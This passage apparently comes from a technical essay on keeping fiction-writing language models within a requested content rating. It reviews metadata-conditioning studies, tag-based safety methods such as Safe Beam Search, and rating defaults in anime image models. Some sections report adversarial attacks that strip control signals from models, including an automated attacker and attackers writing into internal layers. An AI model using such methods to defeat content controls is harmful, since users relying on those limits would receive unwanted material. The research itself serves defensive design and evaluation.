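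Amplifying a label too much spoils the writing. Fan and colleagues gave their model a label for personal blogs about fashion and beauty, and asked it to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1, the model gave a sensible reason and then changed the subject to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, the reason it gave was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4, it was that he had worn too much jewellery. Amplifying a General rating too much might similarly turn a restrained romance for adults into a story for small children.

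The scores in the table are also indirect evidence of control, because GPT-4o judged how good the continuations were, not whether a reader could have guessed the label from them. Each continuation was only 64 tokens long, even shorter than in the toxicity test.

#### A result that did not replicate

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo and could not reproduce its benefit. On nine tests, their MeCo model averaged 46.7%, the same as their ordinary model. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software may explain this. A model that had addresses on a random 90% of its text throughout training averaged 47.8%, so addresses still seemed to help. It is doubtful whether saving all the unlabelled text for the end is best.

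*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, changed another of the conclusions by finding that quality scores and topics could speed up learning if they were detailed enough. Rounding the quality score to a single digit removed the benefit, and so did choosing topics from a fixed list instead of letting a model describe them freely. AO3's freeform tags are detailed by this standard, so they might speed up learning enough to offset some of the compute that headers add. Its five ratings are coarse and probably wouldn't. Whether a rating speeds up learning makes little difference to how well it keeps sex scenes out of mild stories.

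### Quality labels in larger models

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled experiments here, on models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters. A separate language model judged the quality of each document, and the researchers put its judgement before the text, either as one of five levels from "low" to "high" or as a critique of one or two sentences. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, the five-level labels raised the average score on eight tests from 43.1 to 48.7, with the largest gains in mathematics and programming. In some comparisons, ordinary training needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same score, even after counting the computation used for labelling.

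In one set of experiments, Cui and colleagues also tested the model without a label, and it did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. The improvement therefore came from setting the label, which determined whether the model drew on the good or the mediocre solutions to mathematics problems in its training data. The proposal depends on labels working the same way for mild and explicit stories.

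The researchers kept using the labels during supervised finetuning, a part of post-training in which the model learns from sample conversations. They put the label in the system message, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. Average scores were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than without labels. This partly fills the gap left by Gao and colleagues by showing that labels can still be useful in post-training if the developer keeps including them. It remains unclear whether the labels would still have an effect if the developer stopped.

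As with toxicity, the model only has to follow labels at one end of the scale, because no user will ask for a low-quality proof. The tests also counted correct answers, which is very different from judging the register of a love scene.

A model can very likely learn the difference between General and Explicit. Models have already learned to tell good mathematics from bad, and that difference is much harder to see in the text. Whether a model can learn the difference between Mature and Explicit is less certain, because writers apply those two ratings differently.

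### Choosing the form of the label

The experiments attached their labels in quite different ways:

| Experiment | Form of the label | Position | Does the model learn to predict it? | Text without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Source names and web addresses | Start of every sequence | No, for the main code | None |
| Korbak and colleagues | Two special tokens | Before every sentence | Yes | 1% of sentences, at random |
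| Gao and colleagues | Web address in plain text | Start of the document | No | Last 10% of training |
| Fan and colleagues, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Plain text between special markers | Start of every sequence | No | 10%, at random |
| Cui and colleagues | Quality level or critique in plain words | Start of the document | Yes, except in finetuning | About 85% in some runs |

None of them compared all of these choices, and the existing comparisons mostly measured test scores. A developer working with archive labels would have to decide partly by reasoning about what the labels are for.

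#### Special tokens or plain words

A special token never occurs in ordinary writing, so the word "explicit" in a character's dialogue can't be mistaken for the label. The software can also prevent the model from generating the token. But the model needs many examples to learn what a new token means. Each of the five ratings appears on a huge number of stories, so the model can learn a token for each, but this approach wouldn't work for millions of freeform tags.

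Labels written in plain words carry some meaning. Gao and colleagues found that this meaning isn't necessary for faster learning, because replacing each web address with a random string worked just as well. The meaning does matter for labels the model hasn't seen before. Gao and colleagues improved test scores by using suitable addresses they had made up, such as factquizmaster.com, which would make no sense to a model that had learned only random strings. Cui and colleagues got a higher average with written critiques than with their five fixed levels, 55.7 against 53.1, so a model can evidently use long and varied labels.

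The format in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* combines the advantages of both. It puts a plain-language label between an opening and a closing special token. An AO3 header, including any jokes in its tags, would fit easily between the two tokens.

#### At the start or repeated

Fan and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. An 80,000-word novel would fill about 26 of these, and their method would put the label at the start of each one. A 60-token label would add only about 1.5% to the text.

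Gao and colleagues started every sequence with a new document, which meant discarding some text. Doing the same with fan fiction could bias the training data. If the discarded text came mostly from the ends of long stories, the data would include the first chapters of many slow romances but not the later ones, where the sex scenes are. The model would then learn to associate the "Explicit" rating with text that is too mild.

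Korbak and colleagues put a label before nearly every sentence. Putting a 60-token header before each 20-token sentence would make the text four times as long, while a single token for the rating would add only about 5%. A developer could therefore put the full header at the start of each sequence and repeat only the rating more often. The newest method, from Castillo and colleagues, feeds labels to the model through a separate channel instead of putting them in the text.

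*Beyond URLs* also tested labels at the end of the text, where they can't guide the writing. This taught the model to work out the label from the text, and it became very accurate at predicting detailed quality scores. A fiction model trained the same way could perhaps rate its own finished story, and the software could discard the story if the rating was too high.

#### Whether the model should learn to predict the label

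When the label comes first, the developer can count or ignore the model's errors in predicting it. Gao and colleagues ignored them because early trials suggested that counting them slightly reduced test scores. Cui and colleagues counted them, so that the model would learn how the feedback relates to the document, and still got good results. The choice probably has little effect on the model's ability.

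For this proposal, the better argument against teaching the model to write labels is safety. Korbak and colleagues' model learned to predict the label of each new sentence, so during generation it could have produced a "bad" token and continued with text to match. They prevented this by setting the probability of both label tokens to zero. A model that has learned to write AO3 headers could similarly finish a General story and begin another with an Explicit header. The label is supposed to come from outside the model, so there is little reason to teach the model to write it. If the developer does so anyway, the software should block the token that opens a header.

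#### One label or several

The evidence on combining labels, such as a rating with freeform tags, is mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, a model trained with both web addresses and quality scores averaged 46.1%, worse than with addresses alone and slightly worse than with no labels. In *Beyond URLs*, a model trained with addresses and more detailed quality scores learned faster at first but ended up no better than an ordinary one. Both results concern general knowledge, though, and the product reviews from Keskar and colleagues suggest that two labels can steer a text together.

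The model could also learn to rely on the wrong part of the header. If the tag "Smut" predicts sex scenes better than the rating does, the model will learn to rely more on the tag. It might then treat a header without "Smut" as fairly safe whatever the rating, and a header with many romantic tags as a request for explicit material. Leaving out each part of the header at random during training might prevent this, because the model would have to learn what the rating means without the tags. None of these experiments tested this on ratings and tags.

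Some combinations of labels should never be given to the model. For example, very few stories are both rated General and tagged "Smut", and those few are probably jokes or mistakes, so the model's output would be unpredictable.

#### How often to leave the label out

A model that always sees a label in training may work badly without one. When Gao and colleagues kept web addresses on all the training text and then tested the model without them, its average score fell to 50.3%, more than five points below an ordinary model's. Leaving out the address 10% of the time prevented this. Amplification also depends on unlabelled examples, because it needs a sensible prediction without the label for comparison.

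Labels may not need to cover most of the data. Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model and found that labelling only the 15% of the text most relevant to mathematics and programming gave almost the same average score as labelling all of it (53.1 against 53.2). This is encouraging for a developer whose only labelled text is fan fiction, although unlabelled erotica elsewhere in the data would still be a problem.

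If the developer removes headers at random, some explicit stories will lose theirs, and the model could then write explicit material unasked whenever a fault in the product drops the header. The developer could instead remove headers only from General and Teen stories, so that the model writes mild material by default. The unlabelled erotica in the training data would make that default less mild, and a mild default would also leave a smaller difference for amplification to exaggerate.

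Researchers can measure the effect of labels by testing models with and without them, both in training and in use. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news articles, has a suitable design. It trained some models with each article's web address, country and continent and others without, and separately varied whether these labels were present in use. For a fiction model, the same design would give four leakage rates, one for each combination. The rate for a model trained with labels but used without them would show what users could expect whenever the software failed to set a rating.

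## When the story so far conflicts with the label

The fifth premise is that the model still follows the label when the story so far conflicts with it. Most experiments on labels barely tested this. Their texts were short, and little in them contradicted the label, except for the prompts that Korbak and colleagues used to provoke abusive output. In the office romance, the contradiction builds up over pages, and the user may write much of the conflicting text.

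### How ambiguous paragraphs add up

Without a fixed label, a model relies on the label it infers, and every paragraph changes that label. In the earlier example, two suggestive sentences were enough to cause drift. Milder text can have the same effect if there is more of it.

Suppose 1% of the romances in the training data are explicit. The story opens with four paragraphs that would suit either kind. The colleagues share a taxi, he lends her his jacket, they talk about people they used to love, and she asks him up for a drink. Each paragraph is three times as common in explicit stories as in others, so it triples the odds that this story is explicit. As before, suppose an explicit story would move on to a sex scene next 60% of the time, and any other story 1% of the time.

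| Paragraphs so far | Odds that the story is explicit | Probability that it is explicit | Chance of a sex scene next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 3:99 | 3% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 9:99 | 8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 27:99 | 21% | 14% |
| 4 | 81:99 | 45% | 28% |

The numbers are invented, and a real rise would probably be slower because four romantic paragraphs in a row partly repeat the same evidence. Still, the chance of a sex scene in this example rises from under 2% to more than a quarter, even though nothing in the four paragraphs is explicit.

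How often stories turn explicit depends on who writes the paragraphs. If a perfect predictor wrote each whole story, picking every token with its predicted probability, some stories would drift towards the explicit register and others away from it. About 1% would end up explicit, the same share as in the training data. A user's paragraphs don't balance out like this. Someone who loves slow romances may open every story with a taxi and a jacket, and the model would put the odds of an explicit story near even every time. Castillo and colleagues make the same point about their toy example of Wikipedia and Reddit, where the model's belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context".

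### Why a fixed label can still fail

With a General label set from outside, an ideal predictor would let the taxi and the jacket affect only the plot. A real model has to learn from examples what the label means for each kind of text, and it has the fewest examples of text that strongly conflicts with its label.

The training data should include plenty of stories that contain warm text but don't become explicit. Even after all four paragraphs, 55 of every 100 stories in the table are not explicit, because explicit stories were so rare to begin with. But almost no correctly rated General story contains an explicit sentence, so most training examples with a General label above explicit text will be misrated stories, which tend to stay explicit. From these examples, a model would correctly learn to disregard the label once the text contains an explicit sentence, whether the user typed it or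 the model wrote it by mistake. This is when a user needs the label to work.

In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) measured a conflict between label and context in a much simpler task. They trained BART, a small language model, to write short or long news headlines according to a control code, then requested both lengths for every article. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when it matched the length of the article's real headline, and 64.1% of the time when it didn't.

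The model had apparently learned to rely partly on the article. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and so did articles containing certain words. These clues were fairly weak, since a separate program that saw only the article guessed the headline's length correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Some of the gap may have another cause, since a complicated story can be hard to fit into a short headline. But a scene in which a couple heads upstairs is much stronger evidence about the next page than an article is about the length of its headline, so a rating could lose more of its effect than this code did.

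Another example is CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues pretrained with control codes. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) compared it with several models that had no codes. Given only the Wikipedia code, CTRL was clearly less toxic than the others. The researchers then added the first half of a sentence from the web, about 12 tokens on average, and had the model finish each one 25 times. The table shows the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 endings was toxic.

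| Opening | Code for general web pages | Code for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 85% | 82% |
| Not toxic | 50% | 44% |

The Wikipedia code worked when the model started from a blank page, but it lost most of its advantage within a line of text. Premise 5 rules out this failure. CTRL is an old model, and its codes weren't trained to control toxicity, so a label made for that purpose might do better. Gehman and colleagues tested such a label by giving GPT-2 a short extra round of training on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic. The "non-toxic" label lowered the share only from 88% to 84% for toxic openings and from 48% to 44% for the others.

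Researchers could easily run a comparable test for fiction on any model trained with ratings. They could take 1,000 passages from Explicit stories that stop just before a sex scene, put a General label above each, and count how often the model's continuation is explicit. Repeating this with passages that stop a page earlier, or a paragraph into the scene, would show how far the text can contradict the label before the model stops following the label.

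### Training on examples that conflict

If conflicts are too rare in the training data, a developer can create more. Chai and colleagues first trained the model in the ordinary way, then had it write a short headline for every article that had a long one, and vice versa. They discarded the new headlines that came out the wrong length and retrained the model on the rest plus the originals. On a test with equal numbers of short and long headlines, the retrained model followed the code 82.5% of the time, up from 78.0%. In a second task, writing the next sentence of a review with a given purpose, the rate rose from 76.5% to 87.1%.

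They also tried an easier remedy, repeating the rare combinations already in the data. That hardly helped with headlines (79.0%) and seemed to make results on the review task worse (71.2%). For fiction, this suggests that repeating the few mild stories that come close to a sex scene may not be enough. A developer would have to produce new ones by taking romantic passages from Explicit stories and having a model continue them under a General label, so that the colleagues say goodnight or the chapter ends at the bedroom door. A classifier would then discard the continuations that turned explicit. Doing the same with passages that are already explicit would supply examples of explicit text with a mild continuation under a General label, which no correctly rated story contains.

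A model can be trained to follow a label even when the text plainly contradicts it. In *Semantic Overlays* (2026), researchers attached marks to snippets of code. Each mark named a programming language and was separate from the text itself. During training, they kept the marks unrelated to the language that the question asked about, so the model couldn't succeed by assuming that every question was about the marked snippet. When asked what language a marked snippet was in, the model gave the language named by the mark every time.

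Writing was harder than answering questions. One version of the method made the model write in the named language 97% of the time, but it attempted the task in the marked snippet only 5% of the time and otherwise produced generic code. Another version attempted the task 58% of the time. A romance model with this fault would stay within its General rating by dropping the two colleagues from the story. Anyone measuring leakage should therefore also check that the model is continuing the same story.

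### Models that lose their label

Training a model with labels also affects how it behaves when it isn't given one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages, where they knew the hidden category of every string.

The researchers built each string by applying five sets of rules in turn. Each set came in two versions, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and the choice of versions was the hidden category. In training, half the strings carried labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices, and the other half had blanks in place of the labels. A comparison model was trained with blanks on every string. All the models then completed strings without labels, and the researchers counted how many completions were grammatical.

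| Choices revealed by the labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To find out why the models did so badly on short prompts, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the hidden category from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but did better than chance on the model trained without labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

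Their explanation is that training with labels gives a model good practice at predicting text once the category is known, but less practice at working out the category from the text, because the label often states it. A long prompt hides this weakness by making the category obvious. The models' average prediction loss without labels was almost identical, so a developer who checked only the loss would miss the problem.

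A product that usually sets a rating but sometimes omits it could have the same weakness, because without the label the model might be slow to recognise that a short request calls for a children's story. Leaving labels off a tenth of the text fixed a similar problem in Gao and colleagues' model, but in this experiment half the strings had no labels and the model still failed on short prompts. A single label did no harm at five tokens and seemed to help at 25, so a rating alone may carry less risk than a full header of tags. Five symbols of an artificial language are hard to compare with a sentence of English, though, and nobody has measured how much of a real story a model would need before the problem went away.

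### Tags inside the text

As a story grows, a label at the top gets further from the text being written. The alternative is to place labels throughout the text, as Korbak and colleagues did by labelling each sentence, so that the model has to account for register repeatedly.

In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, Dearnaley proposes tags that mark where each stretch of safe-for-work or not-safe-for-work text begins and ends. The model learns to predict these tags along with the words. When the model writes a story, the software starts it inside a safe stretch and sets the probability of leaving that stretch to zero. If a user wants explicit material, the software allows the not-safe-for-work tag. The software could also make that tag less likely without banning it, so that explicit scenes appear only where the story so far makes them very likely.

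The software can also record the probability that the model assigned to the "not safe" tag before the ban. This makes visible the model's inferred label, which is normally hidden inside its predictions. Dearnaley calls this probability a warning light. In the romance, it would rise paragraph by paragraph, much like the figures in the table of odds, and a product could intervene before anything explicit appeared.

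Even with the "not safe" tag banned, however, the model can still write a sex scene without the tag. Suppose the story has reached the fourth paragraph, where the chance of a sex scene is about 28%, and suppose that whoever tagged the training data missed one explicit scene in ten. Without a ban, the model would open the tag and write the scene about 25% of the time, and write the scene with no tag nearly 3% of the time. The ban removes the 25% and spreads it across the other continuations, so the total chance of a scene falls from 28% to about 3.7%. The remaining risk comes from mistakes in the tagging, so better control of the tag can't reduce it.

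Dearnaley also expects problems from skilled attackers and from drawing a sharp line where the boundary is fuzzy, though graded tags might help with the second. A commenter objected that a model unable to write anything tagged "bad" couldn't warn people about bad things. Dearnaley replied that the tags should mark examples of a behaviour, not discussion of it, and that brief clinical language would generally count as safe for work. Under that rule, the model would still answer the patient asking about sex after a hip replacement.

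#### The harmfulness tag and Safe Beam Search

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind with a single tag. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models and used classifiers to score the training text for harm, including sexual content. They inserted a harmfulness tag only into text that scored as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the text's length.

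A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would give the tag a probability of about 5% in text it was certain was unsafe and 0% in text it was certain was safe. When it was uncertain, the probability would be 0.05 × P(unsafe | text so far), so multiplying the tag's probability by 20 gives the model's estimate of how likely the text is to be unsafe. If the tag marked explicit text, the romance after four paragraphs would give 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%.

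Safe Beam Search uses this probability to choose between continuations. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate texts in play, called beams, and extends the most probable ones. The safe version adds a filter:

1. Extend each candidate text by several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended text, look one token ahead and compute the probability of the harmfulness tag.
3. Discard the half of the texts with the highest tag probabilities.
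4. Keep the most probable of the rest, and return to step 1.

Suppose the romance has reached "He put his hand on her", and the six possible next words, from most to least probable, are "thigh", "shoulder", "waist", "arm", "hip" and "sleeve". The tag is most likely after "thigh", "hip" and "waist", so the software removes these. If it keeps two candidates, it continues with the two most probable remaining words, "shoulder" and "arm". When the text is long enough, the software outputs the most probable candidate.

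The filter works at every token, so it can catch drift early. But it only compares candidates with each other, so it would keep three of six continuations even if all were explicit, and discard three even if all were harmless. A fixed limit might suit fiction better. Dearnaley suggests in reply to a comment that software could back up and try again whenever a score passes the permitted level. Beam search also tends to favour predictable wording, which is a drawback in fiction. However, a product could switch the filter off for a user who had requested explicit material, and the model would still be able to write it.

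Maini and colleagues tested whether a model has to learn the tag in pretraining. One model did, and another learned it only during instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Both then had further training on school mathematics, which often weakens safety despite being unrelated to it. Afterwards the first model complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%.

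The comparison seems to overstate the tag's effect. The second model had standard pretraining, whereas the first apparently also learned from rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and lessons about ethics. With those additions but no tag, the rate was 20.0%, so the tag and the search together account for a fall from 20% to about 8%, which is still substantial. The test also used openly harmful requests, so it measured whether the model would produce forbidden content, not whether an innocent story would drift into it.

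In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then added the tagged text and the other safety material. With Safe Beam Search, models generally did best when the tags were there from the start, except in a test with adversarial text tuned to each model, where starting at 20% or 60% worked better. Models trained with tags from the start also separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly in their internal activity.

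The models that started on tagged text earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more safety material didn't consistently make their models safer. That argument is good for ordinary generation, where a later start often did better, but weaker for Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged text usually did best. A developer with a limited supply of labelled stories would probably still be wise to use some of them early.

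Early tags had small drawbacks. With the search switched on, these models refused slightly more harmless requests, although the answers they did give were more often helpful. Some replies also ended abruptly because the model produced the tag itself. The researchers suggest replacing such a reply with a standard refusal, which is reasonable for a chatbot but irritating well into a long story. A fiction product could instead go back a paragraph and try another direction.

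### A separate channel for the label

A header or tag sits in the same stream of tokens as the story, so the model has to weigh it against the rest of the text. Castillo and colleagues moved the label out of that stream. In their model, Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, one part processes a list of control features and the other writes the text. The writing part can use the list at every step, but the text can't change how the model processes the list.

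To make the features, they ran the training text through another model, Gemma 3, in stretches of about 256 tokens. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They discarded features that were unclear, extremely rare or present in most of the text, merged those with similar meanings, and kept a selection that covered the text well. This reduced the 65,536 features to 844 control features. For each stretch of training text, the list named up to 48 features it contained and up to 48 it lacked.

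They also created conflicts on purpose. At 15% of the boundaries between stretches, they cut the documents and shuffled the continuations, which they call splicing. A page about volcanoes might continue as a page about income tax, with only the control features to indicate the change. At these cuts, the list of missing features included features of the original continuation. The model was therefore trained on millions of cases in which the earlier text suggested one continuation but the label correctly indicated another.

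Splicing fan fiction stories together could supply examples that an archive lacks, such as an explicit paragraph followed by a mild one under a mild label. But the mild paragraph would come from a different story, so the model might learn to obey the label by changing the subject. Chai and colleagues had their model write continuations that stay with the same article, so their method is a better guide to ending a love scene smoothly.

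In a smaller experiment with models of about 400 million parameters, splicing increased the effect of the control features by 12% at the strongest setting, without making the text less fluent. It barely changed how well the model resisted attack. In ordinary models of the same size, which had no separate channel, splicing appeared to make steering worse, so it may be of little use with a header at the top of a story.

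#### How well the channel resists conflicting text

In the main test, Castillo and colleagues had each model bring a given concept, such as loans and mortgages, into its answers to unrelated questions. An automated attacker then added text to each question to try to remove the concept while keeping the answer fluent. A language model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the answers before and after the attack.

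| How the model received the concept | Share of the score that survived |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control features computed from example texts | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, control features derived from a one-sentence description | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, post-trained to follow an instruction about the concept | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, post-trained to follow a list of control features | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 26% |
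| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 19% |

The Pythia rows are a fairer comparison for the 92% than the two prompted models, whose figures are much further from it. Pythia is an older open model of similar size, and Castillo and colleagues post-trained it on the same steered conversations. It kept 85%, so post-training alone can provide much of the protection against this attack. A stronger attacker, itself a trained model, separated the two models more clearly, removing the concept in 21 of 47 cases from the better Pythia version and in 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B. Attackers who could write directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering, but ordinary users of a product can't do that.

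A label that still works under deliberate attack should have a good chance of working when a user's slow romance drifts by accident. But the test's sample answers are only about a hundred words long, so conflicting text had little time to build up. The test also required the model to keep including a concept, whereas a General label requires it to keep leaving one out.

Castillo and colleagues tested the second kind of control separately. They reversed the signal for a concept, so that the features it would normally add became features to avoid. This suppressed the concept effectively and damaged fluency less than the other methods did. But when a written description said that a concept should not appear, the system picked out features related to that concept and steered towards it. A developer who typed "no sexual content" into this interface might get more of it. The developer would have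 to set the prohibition directly in the control features, and that might not work well, because the model learned from educational web pages, which presumably contain few sex scenes.

#### What the channel costs

Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 on ChatCORE, a combined measure of general ability, compared with 0.338 for the post-trained Pythia and 0.431 for Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to their data, because they had the budget to label only 54 billion tokens and repeated them almost ten times. They don't report a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same repeated data without the channel, so this explanation is plausible but untested at that size.

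Labelling took only 5–10% of the computing budget because the text was repeated. With fresh text throughout, it would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining itself. Ratings from an archive require almost no computation, but they apply to whole stories, and a channel that changes every few paragraphs needs a label for each passage. A classifier that judged only how explicit a passage is should need much less computation than one that extracts thousands of features.

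#### When nobody sets the channel

If nobody sets the control features, the model predicts them for each new stretch of text and writes accordingly. The label is again inferred, so the taxi and the jacket can shift the predictions towards the explicit register. The story can then drift as it would in any other model, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might manipulate the predictions through the text, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals.

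Intermediate settings have a milder form of the same problem, because they blend the chosen features with those the model predicts. Only the strongest setting ignores the predictions, but a novelist wouldn't want it for every feature, because a story's location and mood have to change as it goes along. It would be sensible to fix the features for explicitness and let the model predict the others. Even then, innocent-looking features such as bedrooms and undressing could gradually bring a sex scene back, so a developer would have to find out which features tend to accompany sex scenes and test them together. Something outside the model would also have to choose the right value for explicitness in each story before the first line.

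## Turning a user's request into a label

Even a model that follows its label perfectly needs someone to set that label. AO3 readers choose ratings and tags themselves when they filter stories, but users of an assistant type requests such as "something sweet for my sister's birthday". The sixth premise is that some procedure can turn such a request into the right label.

### A rule with three inputs

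The procedure has to consider what the user asked for, what the product allows and who the user is. If the ratings run from General up to Explicit, a simple rule is:

rating = min(request, setting, user)

The rule picks the lowest of three ratings. "Request" is the rating that the user's words call for, "setting" is the highest rating that the product allows, and "user" is the highest rating suitable for that person, given their age for example. If an adult asks for a story about a school reunion in an app that permits erotica, the request might be Teen while the setting and user ratings are both Explicit, so the story should be Teen. An app that always used the highest permitted rating would write an explicit story that the user hadn't asked for.

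The rating only sets a limit, so the procedure also has to choose freeform tags that describe what the user wants. A request for a slow office romance might become the rating "Teen And Up Audiences" with the tags "Slow Burn" and "Coworkers".

When the request exceeds one of the other two values, the product should tell the user. Otherwise someone who asks for erotica gets a tame story without knowing why, and may waste time rewording the request.

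### Who sets the label

A settings page and an age check can supply the last two values. The first is harder, and there are four candidates for the job: the user, through a menu; the operator, meaning the company that runs the product; a separate classifier; and the model that writes the story. They would handle four typical requests differently:

| Request | User's menu | Operator's fixed label | Separate classifier | Writing model |
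|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write me some erotica" | Explicit, if the user has set it | Same as for everyone | Explicit | Explicit |
| "A steamy romance" | The user decides | Same as for everyone | Uncertain | Can ask |
| "Two colleagues work late" | Whatever the menu was last set to | Same as for everyone | Default | Default, but may drift |
| "Keep it tame from here" | Unchanged until the user changes it | Same as for everyone | Lower, if it checks every message | Lower, despite the explicit text above |

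A ratings menu is the closest option to what AO3 offers, and because the user chooses the rating, the model doesn't have to interpret a word like "steamy". But people forget about the menu, so someone who selected Explicit last week may come back for a story for their sister's birthday without changing it. Resetting the menu for each new story would prevent this, though it would require an extra click. The menu should also describe each level, because few people outside fan fiction know how Mature differs from Explicit.

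A label fixed by the operator suits a children's story app. In a general assistant, no single label suits both a user who wants erotica and one who wants a birthday story, so the operator's choice works better as an upper limit.

Developers can test a separate classifier without running the story model, which makes the classifier's mistakes easier to find. But the model's own writing shouldn't count as evidence of what the user wants. If it did, story details such as a shared taxi or a borrowed jacket would raise the label paragraph by paragraph. The classifier still needs the story as context, because a message like "yes, go on" means nothing without it. One compromise is to give the classifier the whole story but raise the label only when the user's latest message asks for more.

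The writing model is probably best at interpreting requests, and it can ask the user what "steamy" means. But if it keeps revising the label as it writes, it is again relying on an inferred label. The software can prevent this by having the model propose a label, then fixing that label before the model starts writing. Developers would need to test requests that contain a "no", because Castillo and colleagues' system steered towards concepts that a description had ruled out.

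Changing the rating partway through a story is difficult, whoever sets the label. If the user asks for a milder story, the text may already contain a sex scene, and the model has to write mild text after it. Changing the header at the top would put a General rating above an explicit scene, as in a misrated story in the training data. Putting the new rating at the point where the user changed their mind is more accurate, but the model would need training examples in which the rating changes partway through. A cruder option is to start a new text with a mild summary of the plot so far, which would lose some detail but remove the explicit scene from the model's context.

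### Choosing a default

When a request says nothing about explicitness, the product can make two errors. It can write a sex scene for someone who didn't want one, or a tame story for someone who hoped for more. The second person can simply ask again, so the first error is usually worse. Suppose that an unwanted sex scene costs 10 points of annoyance, an unwanted tame story costs 2, and a clarifying question costs 0.5. The average cost per request then depends on how many of the people who make it want explicit material:

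| Request | Share wanting explicit material | Cost of a mild label | Cost of an explicit label | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write me some erotica" | 98% | 1.96 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "A steamy romance" | 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| "Two colleagues work late" | 3% | 0.06 | 9.7 | 0.5 |

With these invented numbers, the model sensibly writes the erotica, asks about the steamy romance and keeps the office story mild. If the product can't ask, an explicit label is better than a mild one only when more than 83% of the people making the request want explicit material. If it can, asking is the best choice when that share is between 25% and 95%.

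The case for a mild default doesn't depend much on exactly how bad each kind of mistake is. Gupta and colleagues found that 27% of fiction conversations with ChatGPT were sexually explicit, and the share is presumably lower among people who don't mention sex. Even at 27%, a mild label would be better unless an unwanted tame story were almost three times as bad as an unwanted sex scene. That might be true on a site for erotic fiction, but probably not for a general assistant.

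A mild default could be Teen instead of General. Teen is just below the boundary that AO3 enforces, and it leaves more room for dating, swearing and an unhappy ending. It may still be too tame for a war story, which is a good reason to give violence a separate label.

Whatever the default is, the software should pass it to the model as a label. Leaving the label blank is riskier, as developers of image models have found.

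### Products that already use tags

Users of NovelAI's story models do most of the labelling themselves. An unofficial guide, *Starting your first story in NovelAI*, explains how to put the bracketed line of author, title, tags and genre in the Memory field, which holds text that should stay in the model's context. Users can leave out any of the four but should keep the rest in order. With the Erato model, they can also add one to five stars to indicate the level of popularity the story should imitate. None of these fields is for explicitness, so users have to indicate it through tags or the "Style: SFW" label.

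Anime image models have gone further because many of their training pictures came with ratings. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes one common source, Danbooru, as an image database launched in 2005 and known for its detailed tagging. Developers train a model to produce each picture from its tags, and users then prompt it with a similar list. These models provide useful evidence about defaults but little about drift, because a picture doesn't continue over many pages as a story can.

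In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) randomly removed tags during training, a common way to prepare a model for incomplete prompts, but their model then occasionally produced provocative pictures. This was probably because some explicit pictures had lost the tags that marked them, so the model learned that such pictures can follow an innocent prompt. The researchers then always kept provocative tags, even when they cut the other tags to four or fewer. They report that leaving provocative tags out of a prompt, or steering away from them, then effectively prevented provocative pictures, though they give no counts. They also say that typing the rating "general" provides simple control. Their experience supports removing headers only from mild fan fiction.

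CircleStone Labs' *Anima*, a newer model, has a similar problem. Its documentation warns of "undesired content", especially when a prompt is short, and recommends a standard opening that includes the tag "safe". Its developers also removed tags at random, but they don't say whether that included the safety tags, so the cause could be different. In a review also titled *Anima*, diffusiondoodles repeats the warning and considers it particularly relevant to people who reuse sparse lists of tags.

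Developers also disagree about the default. For *SanaeXL anime V1.0*, SanaeLab recommends a prompt with the rating "sensitive", one step above "safe" on the scale that Anima uses. The prompt template for Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025) includes a rating, and the worked example uses "safe". But the ready-made code omits the rating, so anyone who copies it prompts the model without one.

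CircleStone Labs also advises users to put safety tags in the negative prompt, a list of things to steer away from. The same idea could work for stories. It resembles amplifying a label, except that the software compares the wanted label with an unwanted one instead of with no label:

P(next token) ∝ P(next token | unwanted label) × [P(next token | wanted label) / P(next token | unwanted label)]^γ

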